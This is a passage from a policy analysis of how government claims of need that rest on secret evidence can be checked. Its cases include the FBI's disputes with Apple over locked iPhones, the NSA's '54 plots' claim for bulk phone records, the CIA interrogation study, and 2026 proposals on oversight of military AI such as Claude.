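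Apple's evidence about the burden was weaker. Erik Neuenschwander, its manager of user privacy, estimated that six to ten employees would have to spend much of their time on the software for two to four weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Apple*. That is at most 40 weeks of one person's work, which a company of Apple's size could easily spare. Repeated orders would require more work, although most of it would go into the first version.

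Apple also called the demand unprecedented. The US Department of Justice pointed out that Apple had routinely extracted data from older iPhones for the police, under court orders based on the same law. But Apple was right that the San Bernardino order demanded a new kind of help. It would have made Apple write new software to remove protections it had deliberately added, whereas on the older phones Apple used an ability it already had.

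Apple's prediction that weaker security would hurt "only the well-meaning and law-abiding" was overstated. Many criminals use the protections that come with their phones, so weakening those protections would expose some criminals as well as many innocent people.

The government accused Apple of refusing mainly because it wanted to protect its business model and marketing. Apple did advertise privacy, so it had a commercial reason to fight the order. But neither Apple's commercial interest nor the FBI's desire for a precedent settles whether the software would have endangered other customers or whether the phone held evidence. Engineers could check the claim about a master key by examining how the phone verified its software.

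### The count of 7,775 phones

The San Bernardino case ended without a ruling, and FBI officials increasingly cited the number of devices they could not open to show how serious the problem was. In January 2018 Christopher Wray, Comey's successor, said that in the previous fiscal year the FBI had been unable to get into 7,775 devices it had legal authority to search. Each was tied to "a specific subject, a specific defendant, a specific victim, a specific threat", he said, in remarks quoted in ABA Journal's *FBI overestimated the number of encrypted phones while arguing for workarounds*.

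The figure should have aroused suspicion because the FBI had reported only about 880 such devices in 2016, according to Techdirt's *FBI Director Chris Wray Still Won’t Shut The Fuck Up* (2022). The total had apparently grown almost ninefold in less than two years. The FBI had also changed its counting method in April 2016, when it began combining records from three databases.

In May 2018 the FBI admitted that programming errors in its new method had greatly inflated the count, with some phones counted more than once. Pfefferkorn (2018), in *Why Jimmy Can’t Count*, relayed a Forbes report that a contractor had failed to remove duplicates and had counted encrypted apps and files as separate devices. The FBI had tested the method, but the tests missed the errors. Wray could not have been right that 7,775 devices were each tied to a specific case, because most of them did not exist as separate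 devices.

The Washington Post reported an internal estimate of about 1,200 phones. Fortune (2018) gave the Post's range as 1,000 to 2,000. If 1,200 is right, Wray's figure was about six and a half times the actual number, which had grown by roughly a third since 2016. The growth figure is rough because the FBI may have counted differently in the two years. Even 1,200 locked phones could obstruct many serious investigations, but the increase appears to have been slower than officials had described to Congress.

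Pfefferkorn, a critic of the FBI's campaign against encryption, thought the mistake might have been innocent, but she also suspected that staff who wanted a large number might not have looked hard for errors. There is no direct evidence of this, but the FBI did have an incentive to report a large number. She noted that it had relied on the inflated figures in a budget request to Congress for $21.6 million for its work on encryption.

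The FBI promised an in-depth review, according to The Washington Times (2018). Techdirt reported in August 2022 that the FBI had still not published a new total more than four years later, and no corrected total appears to have come out since. *Attorney General Sessions Delivers Remarks* (Sessions, 2018), a speech by the attorney general at the time, originally gave the number as 7,800. The Justice Department's archived copy, updated in February 2025, replaces the number with two asterisks and a footnote saying that the correct figure "will be substantially lower".

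A corrected total would still not show how many investigations failed because of locked phones. Farook's phone stayed locked for months but contained nothing about the attack, while other phones may contain the only proof of a murder. To assess the harm, the FBI would need a case-by-case record like the one Denning and Baugh urged in 1997.

The number also depends on the FBI's technical abilities, which it keeps secret. In a lawsuit over records about one of the FBI's device analysis units, the ACLU, a civil liberties group, complained that the bureau would not confirm or deny that some of the records existed. The FBI has a legitimate reason for secrecy, since Apple may fix a flaw once it learns that investigators are using it. But secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a phone is inaccessible to everyone or only to the agents who tried to open it.

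### The Pensacola phones

The FBI had better evidence of need in its next major dispute with Apple. On 6 December 2019 Mohammed Saeed Alshamrani, a Saudi air force officer training at a naval air station in Pensacola, Florida, killed three American sailors and wounded eight other people. A sheriff's deputy killed him. Alshamrani left two locked iPhones, one of which he had shot. The FBI repaired both well enough to turn them on but could not get past their passcodes.

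In January 2020 Attorney General William Barr publicly complained that Apple had not given investigators substantive help. Apple replied that it had begun supplying data within hours of the first request and had handed over many gigabytes, including iCloud backups. Barr's complaint was fair only if he meant help unlocking the phones, which Apple would not provide.

Barr and Wray announced on 18 May that the FBI had opened both phones without Apple's help. They said the contents showed that Alshamrani had been in contact for years with al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, the group's branch in Yemen, up to the night before the attack. Barr said the information had also helped American forces strike one of Alshamrani's associates in Yemen.

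This account came from officials who were campaigning for access to encrypted phones, and the public cannot inspect the messages. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen had already claimed responsibility in February, so investigators had some indication of its involvement. But such claims can be false or exaggerated, and messages on the attacker's own phone are much stronger evidence. The detail about his contacts on the last night would have been hard to obtain any other way.

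The four questions have similar answers in the two cases except on the value of the evidence.

| Question | San Bernardino | Pensacola |
|---|---|---|
| Could the scenario happen? | Yes for a locked phone with evidence on it; very doubtful for the cyber pathogen | Yes |
| Would access to the phone do necessary work? | Reasonable to suspect, but the phone revealed nothing about the plot | Probably, if Barr and Wray described the contents accurately |
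| Did Apple's protections block that work? | Yes, for almost four months | Yes, for months |
| Would anything short of Apple's help solve the problem? | Yes, an outside supplier's method | Yes, the FBI's own efforts, but slowly |

The FBI might have been able to act faster in Pensacola. Press reports identified the phones as an iPhone 5 and an iPhone 7 Plus, and in September 2019 a researcher had published a flaw affecting both models. Apple could not repair it in phones it had already sold. The flaw let people run unsigned software, though it would not necessarily have defeated the newer phone's separate protections against passcode guessing. The damage to the phones would also have complicated any method of unlocking them.

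Wray said the FBI's technique was of limited use on other phones, and that months of delay had harmed the investigation. The delay is the strongest argument against relying on alternatives, because a method that works in May can come too late for evidence that agents needed in December. Alshamrani's contacts had months to destroy evidence and change their plans. But to justify making Apple build an unlocking tool, the government would also have to show how much sooner Apple could have opened these phones, and weigh the time saved against the risk to all other iPhone users.

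## Bulk phone records and the claim of 54 foiled plots

In 2013 American politicians defended the National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records by crediting it with foiling 54 terrorist plots. That number came from a genuine list of cases, unlike the FBI's figure of 7,775 locked phones, which came from a counting error. But bulk collection had played no part in most of the cases.

Officials argued that the country needed the records to stop attacks, so this was a use-case claim like Michael's. But it relied on past investigations, which people with security clearances could check one at a time.

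### How the NSA searched the records

The National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting the records in late 2001 on President George W. Bush's authority. From May 2006 it did so under orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. The orders relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The public learned of the programme on 5 June 2013, when The Guardian published a document leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

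Every day, phone companies sent the NSA records of which numbers had called each other, when and for how long. The records covered most Americans' calls but did not include names, locations or anything the callers said. The NSA kept them for five years. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) describes how analysts searched them:

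1. An analyst chose a "seed", usually a phone number.
2. One of 22 designated officials had to find a reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts, that somebody had used the number in connection with a listed terrorist group.
3. Software returned every number that had been in contact with the seed, which was the first "hop".
4. The analyst could then look at the contacts of those numbers, and at the contacts of those contacts, up to three hops from the seed.
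5. The NSA sent the numbers that looked important to the FBI or another agency.

If every number had 75 new contacts, one seed would lead to 5,625 numbers at the second hop and more than 420,000 at the third. The NSA used fewer than 300 seeds in 2012, so the board estimated that a year's searches could take in over 120 million numbers. The true total was probably lower, because different seeds would have shared many contacts. Analysts looked at very few of these records. That year the NSA gave the FBI 12 reports, which contained fewer than 500 numbers in total.

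Without the database, investigators could still demand a suspect's records from a phone company with a court order, a subpoena or a national security letter, which the FBI can issue without a judge's approval. The database had three advantages over such requests.

| | NSA database | Requests to phone companies |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Almost immediate once an official approved the seed | Days or longer, with a separate request to each company |
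| History | Five years | At least 18 months, and longer at some companies |
| Breadth | Three hops | Usually one hop, sometimes two |

### From 54 cases to 54 foiled plots

On 18 June 2013 the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told the House Intelligence Committee that two surveillance programmes had provided "critical leads to help prevent over 50 potential terrorist events". One programme collected phone records, and the other collected the contents of foreigners' emails and calls under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. A week later Alexander gave the number as 54 and said the programmes had "contributed to our understanding" and in many cases helped to disrupt plots, according to ProPublica (2013).

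Alexander later explained that 42 of the cases were plots and 12 involved material support for terrorism, such as sending money. ProPublica's *How the NSA's Claim on Thwarted Terrorist Plots Has Spread* collected statements from politicians and news organisations that described all 54 cases as foiled plots or attacks. The NSA contributed to the confusion with a slide for one of Alexander's speeches that read "54 ATTACKS THWARTED".

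Some politicians then credited the phone records alone. Representative Joe Heck opposed an amendment to stop the bulk collection, which the House narrowly defeated, and said Section 215 had "thwarted 54 terrorist plots against the US". Representative James Lankford told constituents that the phone records programme had interrupted 54 plots in the United States. But members of both parties on the House Intelligence Committee had promoted a handout, *54 Attacks in 20 Countries Thwarted By NSA Collection*, that attributed the cases to both programmes and put only 13 of the plots in the United States.

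Senator Patrick Leahy, who had read the classified list, questioned NSA officials about it at a public Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on 31 July 2013. According to the committee's transcript, *Strengthening Privacy Rights and National Security* (2014), the agency's deputy director, John Inglis, said that 13 cases had a connection to the United States and that phone records had contributed to 12 of them. Leahy asked how many plots would have gone ahead without the records. Inglis replied that the programmes did not work that way, but said that one case, that of Basaaly Moalin, came close to what Leahy was asking about.

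In October Alexander agreed with Leahy that the 54 cases "were not all plots", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Continued Oversight of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2018). The NSA's leaders had therefore abandoned the claim of 54 foiled plots before any outside review was finished.

### Two reviews with access to classified evidence

President Obama had appointed a five-member panel, the President's Review Group, that August to examine American surveillance. Its report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (2013), came out in December. In a passage quoted by Just Security, it found that the phone records were "not essential to preventing attacks" and that investigators could readily have obtained the information in time with conventional orders. It recommended that the government stop storing the records and let phone companies or another private body hold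 them for the NSA to search.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with five members, reviewed each of the 12 cases that involved phone records, asking what the records had achieved and whether narrower requests could have done the same. It received classified briefings and documents, and the NSA demonstrated the system to its members. The board sorted the results into categories, and a case could belong to more than one.

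| What the phone records did | Cases out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Helped rule out a link between a foreign plot and the United States | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Gave the FBI numbers quickly during an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Helped identify an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Directly helped to discover a plot | 0 |
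| Directly helped to disrupt a plot | 0 |

In nearly every case where the records added details, the FBI had obtained the same information independently. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome.

The first row is hard to reconcile with Inglis's testimony. He said the records had contributed to 12 of the 13 cases connected to the United States, but the board described five of its 12 cases as foreign plots in which the records helped rule out a U.S. connection. The NSA may have counted cases as connected to the United States when a connection was only suspected.

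The board let the intelligence agencies check a draft of this analysis for factual errors, which gave the agencies a chance to point out a stronger case. Three members voted to end the programme. The other two, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, thought the majority had undervalued the programme, but neither cited an investigation in which the records had been decisive. Cook agreed that the government had not shown that the programme, as designed, justified its risks to privacy.

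### New America's study of 225 cases

The think tank New America checked the claim against public court records and news coverage of 225 people whom the United States had linked to al-Qaeda or its ideology, according to NHPR's *Review Of Terrorism Cases Finds NSA Spying Helped Very Little* (2014). It found that the phone records had played a notable role in 1.8% of the cases, or about four. NSA surveillance of all kinds had prompted the investigation in 7.5%, or about 17, according to SC Magazine. Traditional methods, such as informants and tips from the public, had started most of the others.

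An article in Lawfare called the study "fatally flawed". Court records often leave out secret intelligence, and a study of people charged in the United States misses plots that foreign police stopped. For more than a quarter of the 225 people, the researchers could not tell how the investigation began. The study alone could not disprove the NSA's claim, but it reached much the same conclusion about phone records as the board, which had seen the secret evidence.

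### Basaaly Moalin

Moalin, a taxi driver in San Diego, was the NSA's best example. The FBI had investigated him in 2003 after a tip and closed the case without finding a link to terrorism. In 2007 the NSA was tracking a phone number in Somalia because it was associated with al-Shabaab, a militant group allied with al-Qaeda. The phone records connected it indirectly to an unidentified number in San Diego.

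The NSA gave the number to the FBI, which used a national security letter to learn that it was Moalin's and then reopened its investigation. In 2013 a jury convicted him and three other men of supporting al-Shabaab. Moalin had sent the group $8,500. No one accused the men of planning an attack.

The phone records provided the lead in this case, but the board thought the FBI might have found the American number anyway, because it had already come up in other investigations. The NSA also already knew the number in Somalia, so it could have asked phone companies which American numbers had been in touch with it, and then requested the records of those numbers. The board acknowledged that this might have taken longer or missed the connection.

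A delay would probably have mattered little. About two months passed between the discovery of the number and the wiretap on Moalin, according to emptywheel (2013), a blog that worked from public court records and suspected they were incomplete.

In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld the convictions but ruled that the bulk collection had been illegal. After reading the classified file, the judges found that the phone records had not tainted the trial evidence. They wrote that any contrary impression given by officials' public statements was "inconsistent with the contents of the classified record". The programme's best example may therefore have been even weaker than the board thought.

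### Najibullah Zazi

The Zazi case involved a much more serious threat. On 6 and 7 September 2009, while monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan under Section 702, the NSA intercepted urgent questions about how to mix explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Zazi, who lived near Denver, and began watching him around the clock. On 9 September he left for New York, where he and his associates planned to bomb the subway.

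The FBI gave Zazi's phone number to the NSA, which searched the phone records for his contacts. The search produced a number that the FBI did not have for Adis Medunjanin, one of the plotters, but the bureau already knew about him and his connection to Zazi. Even the congressional handout that listed the case as a success acknowledged this.

The phone records did not stop the attack or lead investigators to the New York apartments where they found bomb components. While Zazi was in New York, an imam whom the police had questioned about him told him they were interested in him. He gave up the plan and flew home on 12 September, and the FBI arrested him a week later.

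An ordinary request for Zazi's phone records would probably have produced Medunjanin's number, because the two men were in direct contact. The request might have taken a few days, but the FBI knew about Medunjanin and did not arrest him until January 2010. If nobody had known about him, a few days could have mattered a great deal, because a bomber was on his way to New York.

### Speed, reassurance and the next attack

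Sean Joyce, the FBI's deputy director, accepted that the phone records were less valuable than Section 702 but told Leahy's committee that they had closed gaps that existed before the attacks of 11 September 2001. He compared them to baseball players who hit singles, whom a team needs as well as a star.

James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, thought counting foiled plots was too narrow a test and proposed a "peace of mind metric". After the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, officials used the records to check whether the bombers had been part of a further plot against New York. That summer, a threat from al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen led the United States to close several diplomatic posts. Analysts checked every number linked to the United States and found no domestic plot.

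Such checks can free investigators for other work, and Cook argued that they might even protect privacy by keeping the FBI away from innocent people. But phone records can only show that known numbers were not in contact, and a plotter might have used email or a new phone. The board accepted that reassurance had some value but doubted that it justified collecting the whole country's records.

Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA and a member of the Review Group, defended the programme after signing the group's report. In an article reposted by Hot Air (2013), he argued that a programme can be important even if it has not yet been essential to preventing an attack, because it "needs to be successful only once to be invaluable." The Center for Security Policy's *A Critique of the Recommendations* noted that the senior Republicans and Democrats on both congressional intelligence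 committees rejected the Review Group's advice.

The lack of past successes does not refute Morell's argument. If the records would prove decisive once every ten years on average, there would still be about an even chance of no such success in the roughly seven years the programme had operated under court orders.

The board's case-by-case comparison with other tools provided stronger evidence. If ordinary requests could have produced nearly all the useful information in 12 cases that the agencies chose themselves, they could probably do so in most future cases too. The programme also gave no warning of the attempted bombings of an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 and of Times Square in 2010.

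Morell thought the programme would probably have prevented the attacks of 11 September. In early 2000 the NSA listened to calls between an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen and a man named Khalid, without knowing that he was in San Diego. The man was Khalid al-Mihdhar, later one of the hijackers. A database of American calls would have shown where he was. But the NSA had the safe house's number, so the government could have asked phone companies for records of any American calls to it. The CIA also knew that al-Mihdhar had an American visa and failed to tell the FBI.

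The board weighed the programme's small benefits against a large intrusion on privacy. A record of who called a suicide hotline or an HIV clinic can be revealing even without the content of the call, and years of records can map someone's relationships. Amodei later made a similar argument about purchased data. Brand thought the actual intrusion was small, because the records had no names attached and analysts saw very few of them.

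### What the board found about Section 702

In July 2014 the oversight board published a second report, on Section 702, and reached a much more favourable conclusion. In about 30 of the cases it reviewed, the government had first learned of an unknown terrorist or plot from Section 702 information. In about 20 others, the information had helped an existing investigation. More than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism used information from the programme.

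These findings fit Alexander's estimate that Section 702 had supplied the first tip in roughly half of the 54 cases. The same five people, with similar access to secrets, had found little value in the phone records programme and then confirmed the value of Section 702 within six months. They therefore probably did not reject the claims about phone records out of general hostility to surveillance, or apply a standard that no programme could meet.

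Even so, some of the public examples for Section 702 were weaker than officials suggested. ProPublica found that a British tip, not NSA surveillance, had led the authorities to David Headley, who was planning to attack a Danish newspaper. It also cited an Associated Press finding that the FBI could have monitored the email account in the Zazi case under older laws. The board found the programme useful but still recommended tighter rules on searching its data for Americans' messages.

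### The 2015 change in the law

In January 2014 Obama limited searches of the phone records to two hops and required the court to approve seeds except in emergencies. But the bulk collection continued. A year later, the board listed its recommendation to end the programme as "Not implemented", according to Common Dreams (2015).

In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 did not authorise the collection. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act on 2 June, and the bulk collection ended that November. Under the new law, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request those within two hops of a number that the surveillance court had approved. The arrangement was close to what the Review Group had proposed. It kept much of the old system's breadth, but the NSA no longer had its own five-year archive of everyone's call records.

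The replacement also produced little. In 2020 the board reported that it had cost about $100 million over four years and led to 15 intelligence reports. Only two of those gave the FBI information it did not already have, and one led to a new investigation. The NSA had stopped using the system in early 2019, after phone companies repeatedly sent it records it had no legal right to receive.

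## Who can check a claim that rests on secrets

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could discredit the claims about phone records because it could read the classified case files. It would be little help in checking the Department's claims about Claude, because its remit covers counterterrorism but not missile defence, and President Trump removed three of its members in January 2025, leaving only one.

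The claim would have to be checked by a reviewer outside the agency making it who is cleared to see the secret evidence. One candidate is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The Department's inspector general and its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who oversees weapons testing, are also candidates, but they work inside the Department and depend on the law to protect their independence.

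| Reviewer | What it may see | Who can start a review | How long it takes | Can it publish? | How the executive can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | The Department's records, including secret ones | The inspector general, often at Congress's request | Often most of a year | Yes, without the secrets | The secretary can halt reviews that touch operational plans or intelligence |
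| GAO | Most agency records, but it cannot compel access to some intelligence files | A committee, a law or GAO's head | Six months or more | Yes, without the secrets | Withhold records or delay |
| Congressional committee | What agencies hand over or a subpoena obtains | Usually the majority party | Weeks for a hearing, years for a full investigation | Yes, usually after negotiating over secrets | Withhold documents, claim executive privilege |
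| Court reading evidence in private | Evidence that bears on the lawsuit | Somebody the decision has harmed | About six months in Anthropic's cases, often years | Yes, with passages blacked out | Claim that the evidence is a state secret |
| Cleared lawyer or court-appointed expert | What the judge and the government allow | The judge or a party to the case | As long as the case | Only through the court | Refuse a clearance or access |
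| DOT&E | Test plans and results | The director, for programmes under the office's oversight | Months or years, depending on the tests | Yes, in an annual report | Cut its staff or keep a programme off its list |

### Inspectors general and auditors

An inspector general can question officials and read their files without relying on what they choose to tell a court. The Justice Department's inspector general did this in 2018 and established how the FBI had overlooked a way into the San Bernardino phone.

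The job of Defense Department inspector general has become less secure. Trump dismissed Robert Storch, who held it, and more than a dozen other inspectors general in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The defense secretary can also stop a review that requires access to sensitive operational plans, though he must give Congress his reasons. He could probably use that power to stop a review of Claude's role in missile defense.

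The office could still investigate and criticise the Department's own secretary. In April 2025 it began examining Hegseth's use of Signal, a commercial messaging app, to discuss air strikes in Yemen. Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement. The report came out in December and found that he had broken Department policy and created a risk to the mission and the pilots. The inquiry took eight months, although it concerned only a few messages.

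GAO belongs to Congress, so a defense secretary cannot dismiss its staff. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), its audit of the Department's test office, illustrates its method. A Senate committee requested the audit in its report on the previous year's defense bill. From January to June 2026, the auditors examined staffing data and interviewed officials, and they let the Department comment on a draft before publishing it. GAO could examine a use-case claim in much the same way, by asking which operations a usage policy had obstructed, reading the contract, and interviewing any officers who had dropped a plan because of the policy.

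GAO can only recommend changes, however. According to an August letter from Senator Warren's office (2026), the Department had not acted on any of the 13 weapons-testing recommendations GAO made the previous December.

### The Department's test office

Engineers can partly answer whether Claude would do necessary work in an emergency. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to answer questions like this, after soldiers had received rifles that jammed and an anti-aircraft gun had failed its tests. The office oversees tests under realistic conditions and reports directly to the secretary of defense and Congress.

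Hegseth cut the office's staff in May 2025. GAO's breakdown by work area shows 89 civilian posts that month, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The senators' and representatives' letter, citing the same audit, gives the initial fall as 126 to 30, so GAO's breakdown apparently omits some posts. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise for some programmes. They also had less access to the secure rooms they need to examine classified weapons.

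According to CBS News, Robert Behler, who ran the office during Trump's first term, told USNI News that about 30 people could not do everything the law required. He had an interest in defending his old office, but GAO's evidence supports his claim.

The office might not be responsible for Claude at all. The law requires it to oversee programmes above certain cost thresholds and any others that the director or the secretary designates, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO. A software agreement worth up to $200 million could easily fall below those thresholds. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that one of the Department's faster routes for buying weapons is outside the office's formal mandate. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly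 110 programmes on that route.

The public also has a harder time learning what the office finds. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) came out in March, signed by Carroll Quade, an official performing the director's duties. By the end of July, all of the office's unclassified annual reports were gone from its website, according to the letter, which asked Hegseth to restore them.

### The Senate's review of 20 CIA successes

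A congressional committee has more power than an auditor, because it can issue subpoenas and its members write the laws. But the majority party normally decides what to investigate, and the agency under investigation can resist. The Senate Intelligence Committee's study of CIA interrogation is the most thorough example of such an investigation.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA used waterboarding, long sleep deprivation and other brutal methods on prisoners. It told the White House, Congress and the Justice Department that these methods had produced intelligence it could not have obtained otherwise, and that the intelligence had saved lives. The legal opinions that permitted the methods relied on these claims about their operational value.

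The committee voted 14 to 1 in March 2009 to investigate. Its staff worked through more than six million pages of CIA records, wrote a study of over 6,700 pages and published a summary of about 500 in December 2014. The staff chose the 20 successes that the CIA had cited most often or most prominently. For each, they compared when a prisoner gave the information with when the harsh treatment began, and checked whether the government already had the information from another source.

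The committee concluded that the CIA's account was wrong in fundamental respects in all 20 cases. In some, the success had no connection to anything the prisoners said. In the rest, the prisoner had talked before the harsh methods began, or the information only confirmed what the government already knew.

The CIA's formal response, written in 2013 and released with the summary, accepted that the agency had managed the programme badly and had sometimes described its results inaccurately. It insisted that prisoners subjected to the methods had provided valuable intelligence. Two of the disputed cases show where the sides disagreed:

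- **Jose Padilla.** The CIA credited its methods with the capture of Padilla, an American suspected of planning to set off a radioactive bomb. The committee found that a prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, had told FBI agents about the plot in April 2002, more than three months before the CIA began waterboarding him. The committee's Republicans replied that his captors were already depriving him of sleep in April. The CIA admitted that it had gone on citing the bomb plot long after concluding that it was unworkable.
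- **Osama bin Laden's courier.** The committee found that Hassan Ghul had given the best information any prisoner provided about the courier before the CIA used harsh methods on him. The CIA replied that his earlier statements had been partly speculation, and that he supplied a firmer detail afterwards, about a letter the courier had carried.

In both arguments, the two sides had the same evidence but disagreed about how to classify it. Access to secrets let them establish when a prisoner spoke, but not whether sleep deprivation counted as the start of harsh treatment or how valuable a later detail was.

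The CIA originally justified the methods by saying that nothing else would work. It later conceded that it could not know whether other methods would have obtained the same intelligence, and took no position on the question. The committee could not prove in every case that other methods would have worked, but an agency that wants permission to do something extreme should have to show that it is necessary.

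The study had weaknesses. In 2009 the Justice Department widened a criminal inquiry into the interrogations, which made CIA officers reluctant to talk, and the Republicans withdrew from the work. The staff therefore interviewed none of the officers and relied on documents and interviews others had conducted. The Republicans argued that this led to errors. Their objection is fair, although records written at the time are usually better evidence of dates than an officer's memory years later.

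The executive branch also had considerable control over the inquiry. The committee's staff had to work at a CIA site on computers the CIA supplied, and the White House withheld more than 9,000 documents. The CIA's inspector general found that five agency employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, and the director, John Brennan, apologised. The two sides then spent months arguing over what to black out in the report. President Obama had banned the methods in January 2009, almost six years before the public could read the committee's findings.

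The oversight board's review of phone records took well under a year and provoked much less argument about the facts. The board had fewer cases to examine and let the intelligence agencies correct a draft. A review of Michael's scenarios could be even smaller, because there are only a few and much of the evidence is in contracts and test results.

### Judges, cleared lawyers and experts

A judge can read secret evidence in private, without showing it to the other side, but judges do not always do so. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the accident report, and the Air Force said it would reveal military secrets. The Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described mistakes by the Air Force and said very little about the secret equipment on board. A later court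 refused to call the government's claim a fraud, because details of the aircraft might have helped an enemy in the early 1950s. But a judge who had read the report could have weighed that risk at the time.

Someone who reads secret evidence can still miss errors if only one side is allowed to explain it. The surveillance court approved four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications, which a lawyer for Page might have caught.

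Lawyers with security clearances can check some claims that rest on secrets. In the Guantánamo cases, such lawyers read secret evidence against their clients but could not discuss it with them. Since 2015, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has been able to appoint cleared outsiders to argue against the government or explain technology. A judge hearing a case about Claude could similarly appoint a cleared engineer to examine whether a language model could track a missile.

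The executive branch decides who gets a clearance. In 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of lawyers at several firms he considered hostile. Federal judges struck down the orders against the four firms that sued, but a lawyer who depends on a clearance might still hesitate to take a case against the government.

Courts also answer only the legal question before them, so neither ruling in 2026 decided whether any operation required removing Anthropic's limits.

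### Acting first and justifying it afterwards

None of these reviewers could reach a decision during a missile attack. A contract clause for emergencies could let a commander act first, as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act does for urgent wiretaps. That law's procedure has four steps:

1. The attorney general decides that an emergency requires surveillance before a judge could approve it, and that the facts would justify a court order.
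2. The government tells a judge of the surveillance court that it is going ahead.
3. It files a full application within seven days.
4. If the judge refuses, the surveillance stops. The government generally may not use what it collected, unless the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury.

The deadline grew from 24 hours in 1978 to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008. An emergency power can easily expand this way, because more time is always useful to officials.

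The contract could copy most of this. The commander would immediately notify a cleared reviewer and, within a week, explain the danger, what the model did and why another tool would not have worked. The reviewer could be an inspector general or a retired judge, but not the provider, because requiring the provider's approval would recreate the phone call in Michael's story. The provider would learn only whether the use had qualified as an emergency.

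The arrangement would work better for Anthropic's limit on surveillance than for its limit on weapons, because the Department could not undo a strike. If an analyst used Claude to search Americans' records without good reason, the Department could delete the results. For weapons, the penalty would have to affect future uses, for example by suspending the emergency clause for the unit involved until the parties agreed on new terms.

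Reviewers would also have to enforce the deadline. Between 2003 and 2006 the FBI sent phone companies more than 700 "exigent letters", which cited an emergency, asked for records immediately and usually promised that a subpoena would follow. The Justice Department's inspector general found that there had often been no emergency and that no one had been preparing many of the promised subpoenas. The companies had handed over the records on trust, and an AI provider that cannot see how the military uses its model would be in a similar position.

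### Bills and proposals from 2025 and 2026

Several people thought neither the Department nor Anthropic should be writing these rules. Albergotti summarised an argument in Lawfare against a defense secretary and a chief executive haggling over how the military uses such an important technology. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor quoted in Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*, thought Anthropic would probably have been much more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had set limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

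Congress had already provided for a steering committee on the future of AI, a framework for assessing AI models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. After the quarrel with Anthropic, members proposed much more specific limits.

Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in March. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Also in June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand put forward a bill, which her office outlined in *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act Section by Section* (2026), and Representative Tom Barrett, a Republican, proposed the *Amendment to Rules Committee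 Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026).

| Sponsor | Provision for emergencies or fast attacks | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | The secretary may waive the limit on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time | Congress receives notice within five days |
| Kelly | Permits supervised weapons that intercept incoming threats | DOT&E certifies weapons able to operate without human supervision |
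| Schiff | Supervised local defence against fast or mass attacks mostly skips senior review | Senior officials before development and before use; DOT&E oversees testing |
| Gillibrand | Exceptions for local defence, such as missile interception | Contractors report worrying model behaviour within seven days, and the Department then tells Congress |
| Barrett | The secretary may waive the limit for an imminent threat | Congress receives a report within five days |

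All five sponsors allowed for the kind of emergency that Michael described. Kelly, Schiff and Gillibrand did so by exempting a class of defensive uses, an approach Michael had said was impractical in a contract. Schiff's exemption covers a networked defence some distance from the base it protects, unless its field of fire includes a densely populated area.

Slotkin's waiver has the most demanding test. The secretary would have to certify that a weapon is no more likely to produce a result the commander did not intend than trained human operators doing the same job in the same conditions. That addresses Amodei's worry about reliability. But the Department would certify its own weapon, and under both Slotkin's and Barrett's waivers Congress would only receive notice. The surveillance court can refuse an application, whereas Congress would have to pass a new law to overturn a waiver.

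The Senate Armed Services Committee included its own version in its draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the Department's existing review of autonomous weapons into law, require systems to keep records of how they select targets, and create a repository of failures and near misses. It would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft would have DOT&E check that these systems work against an enemy who adapts, although the Department's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

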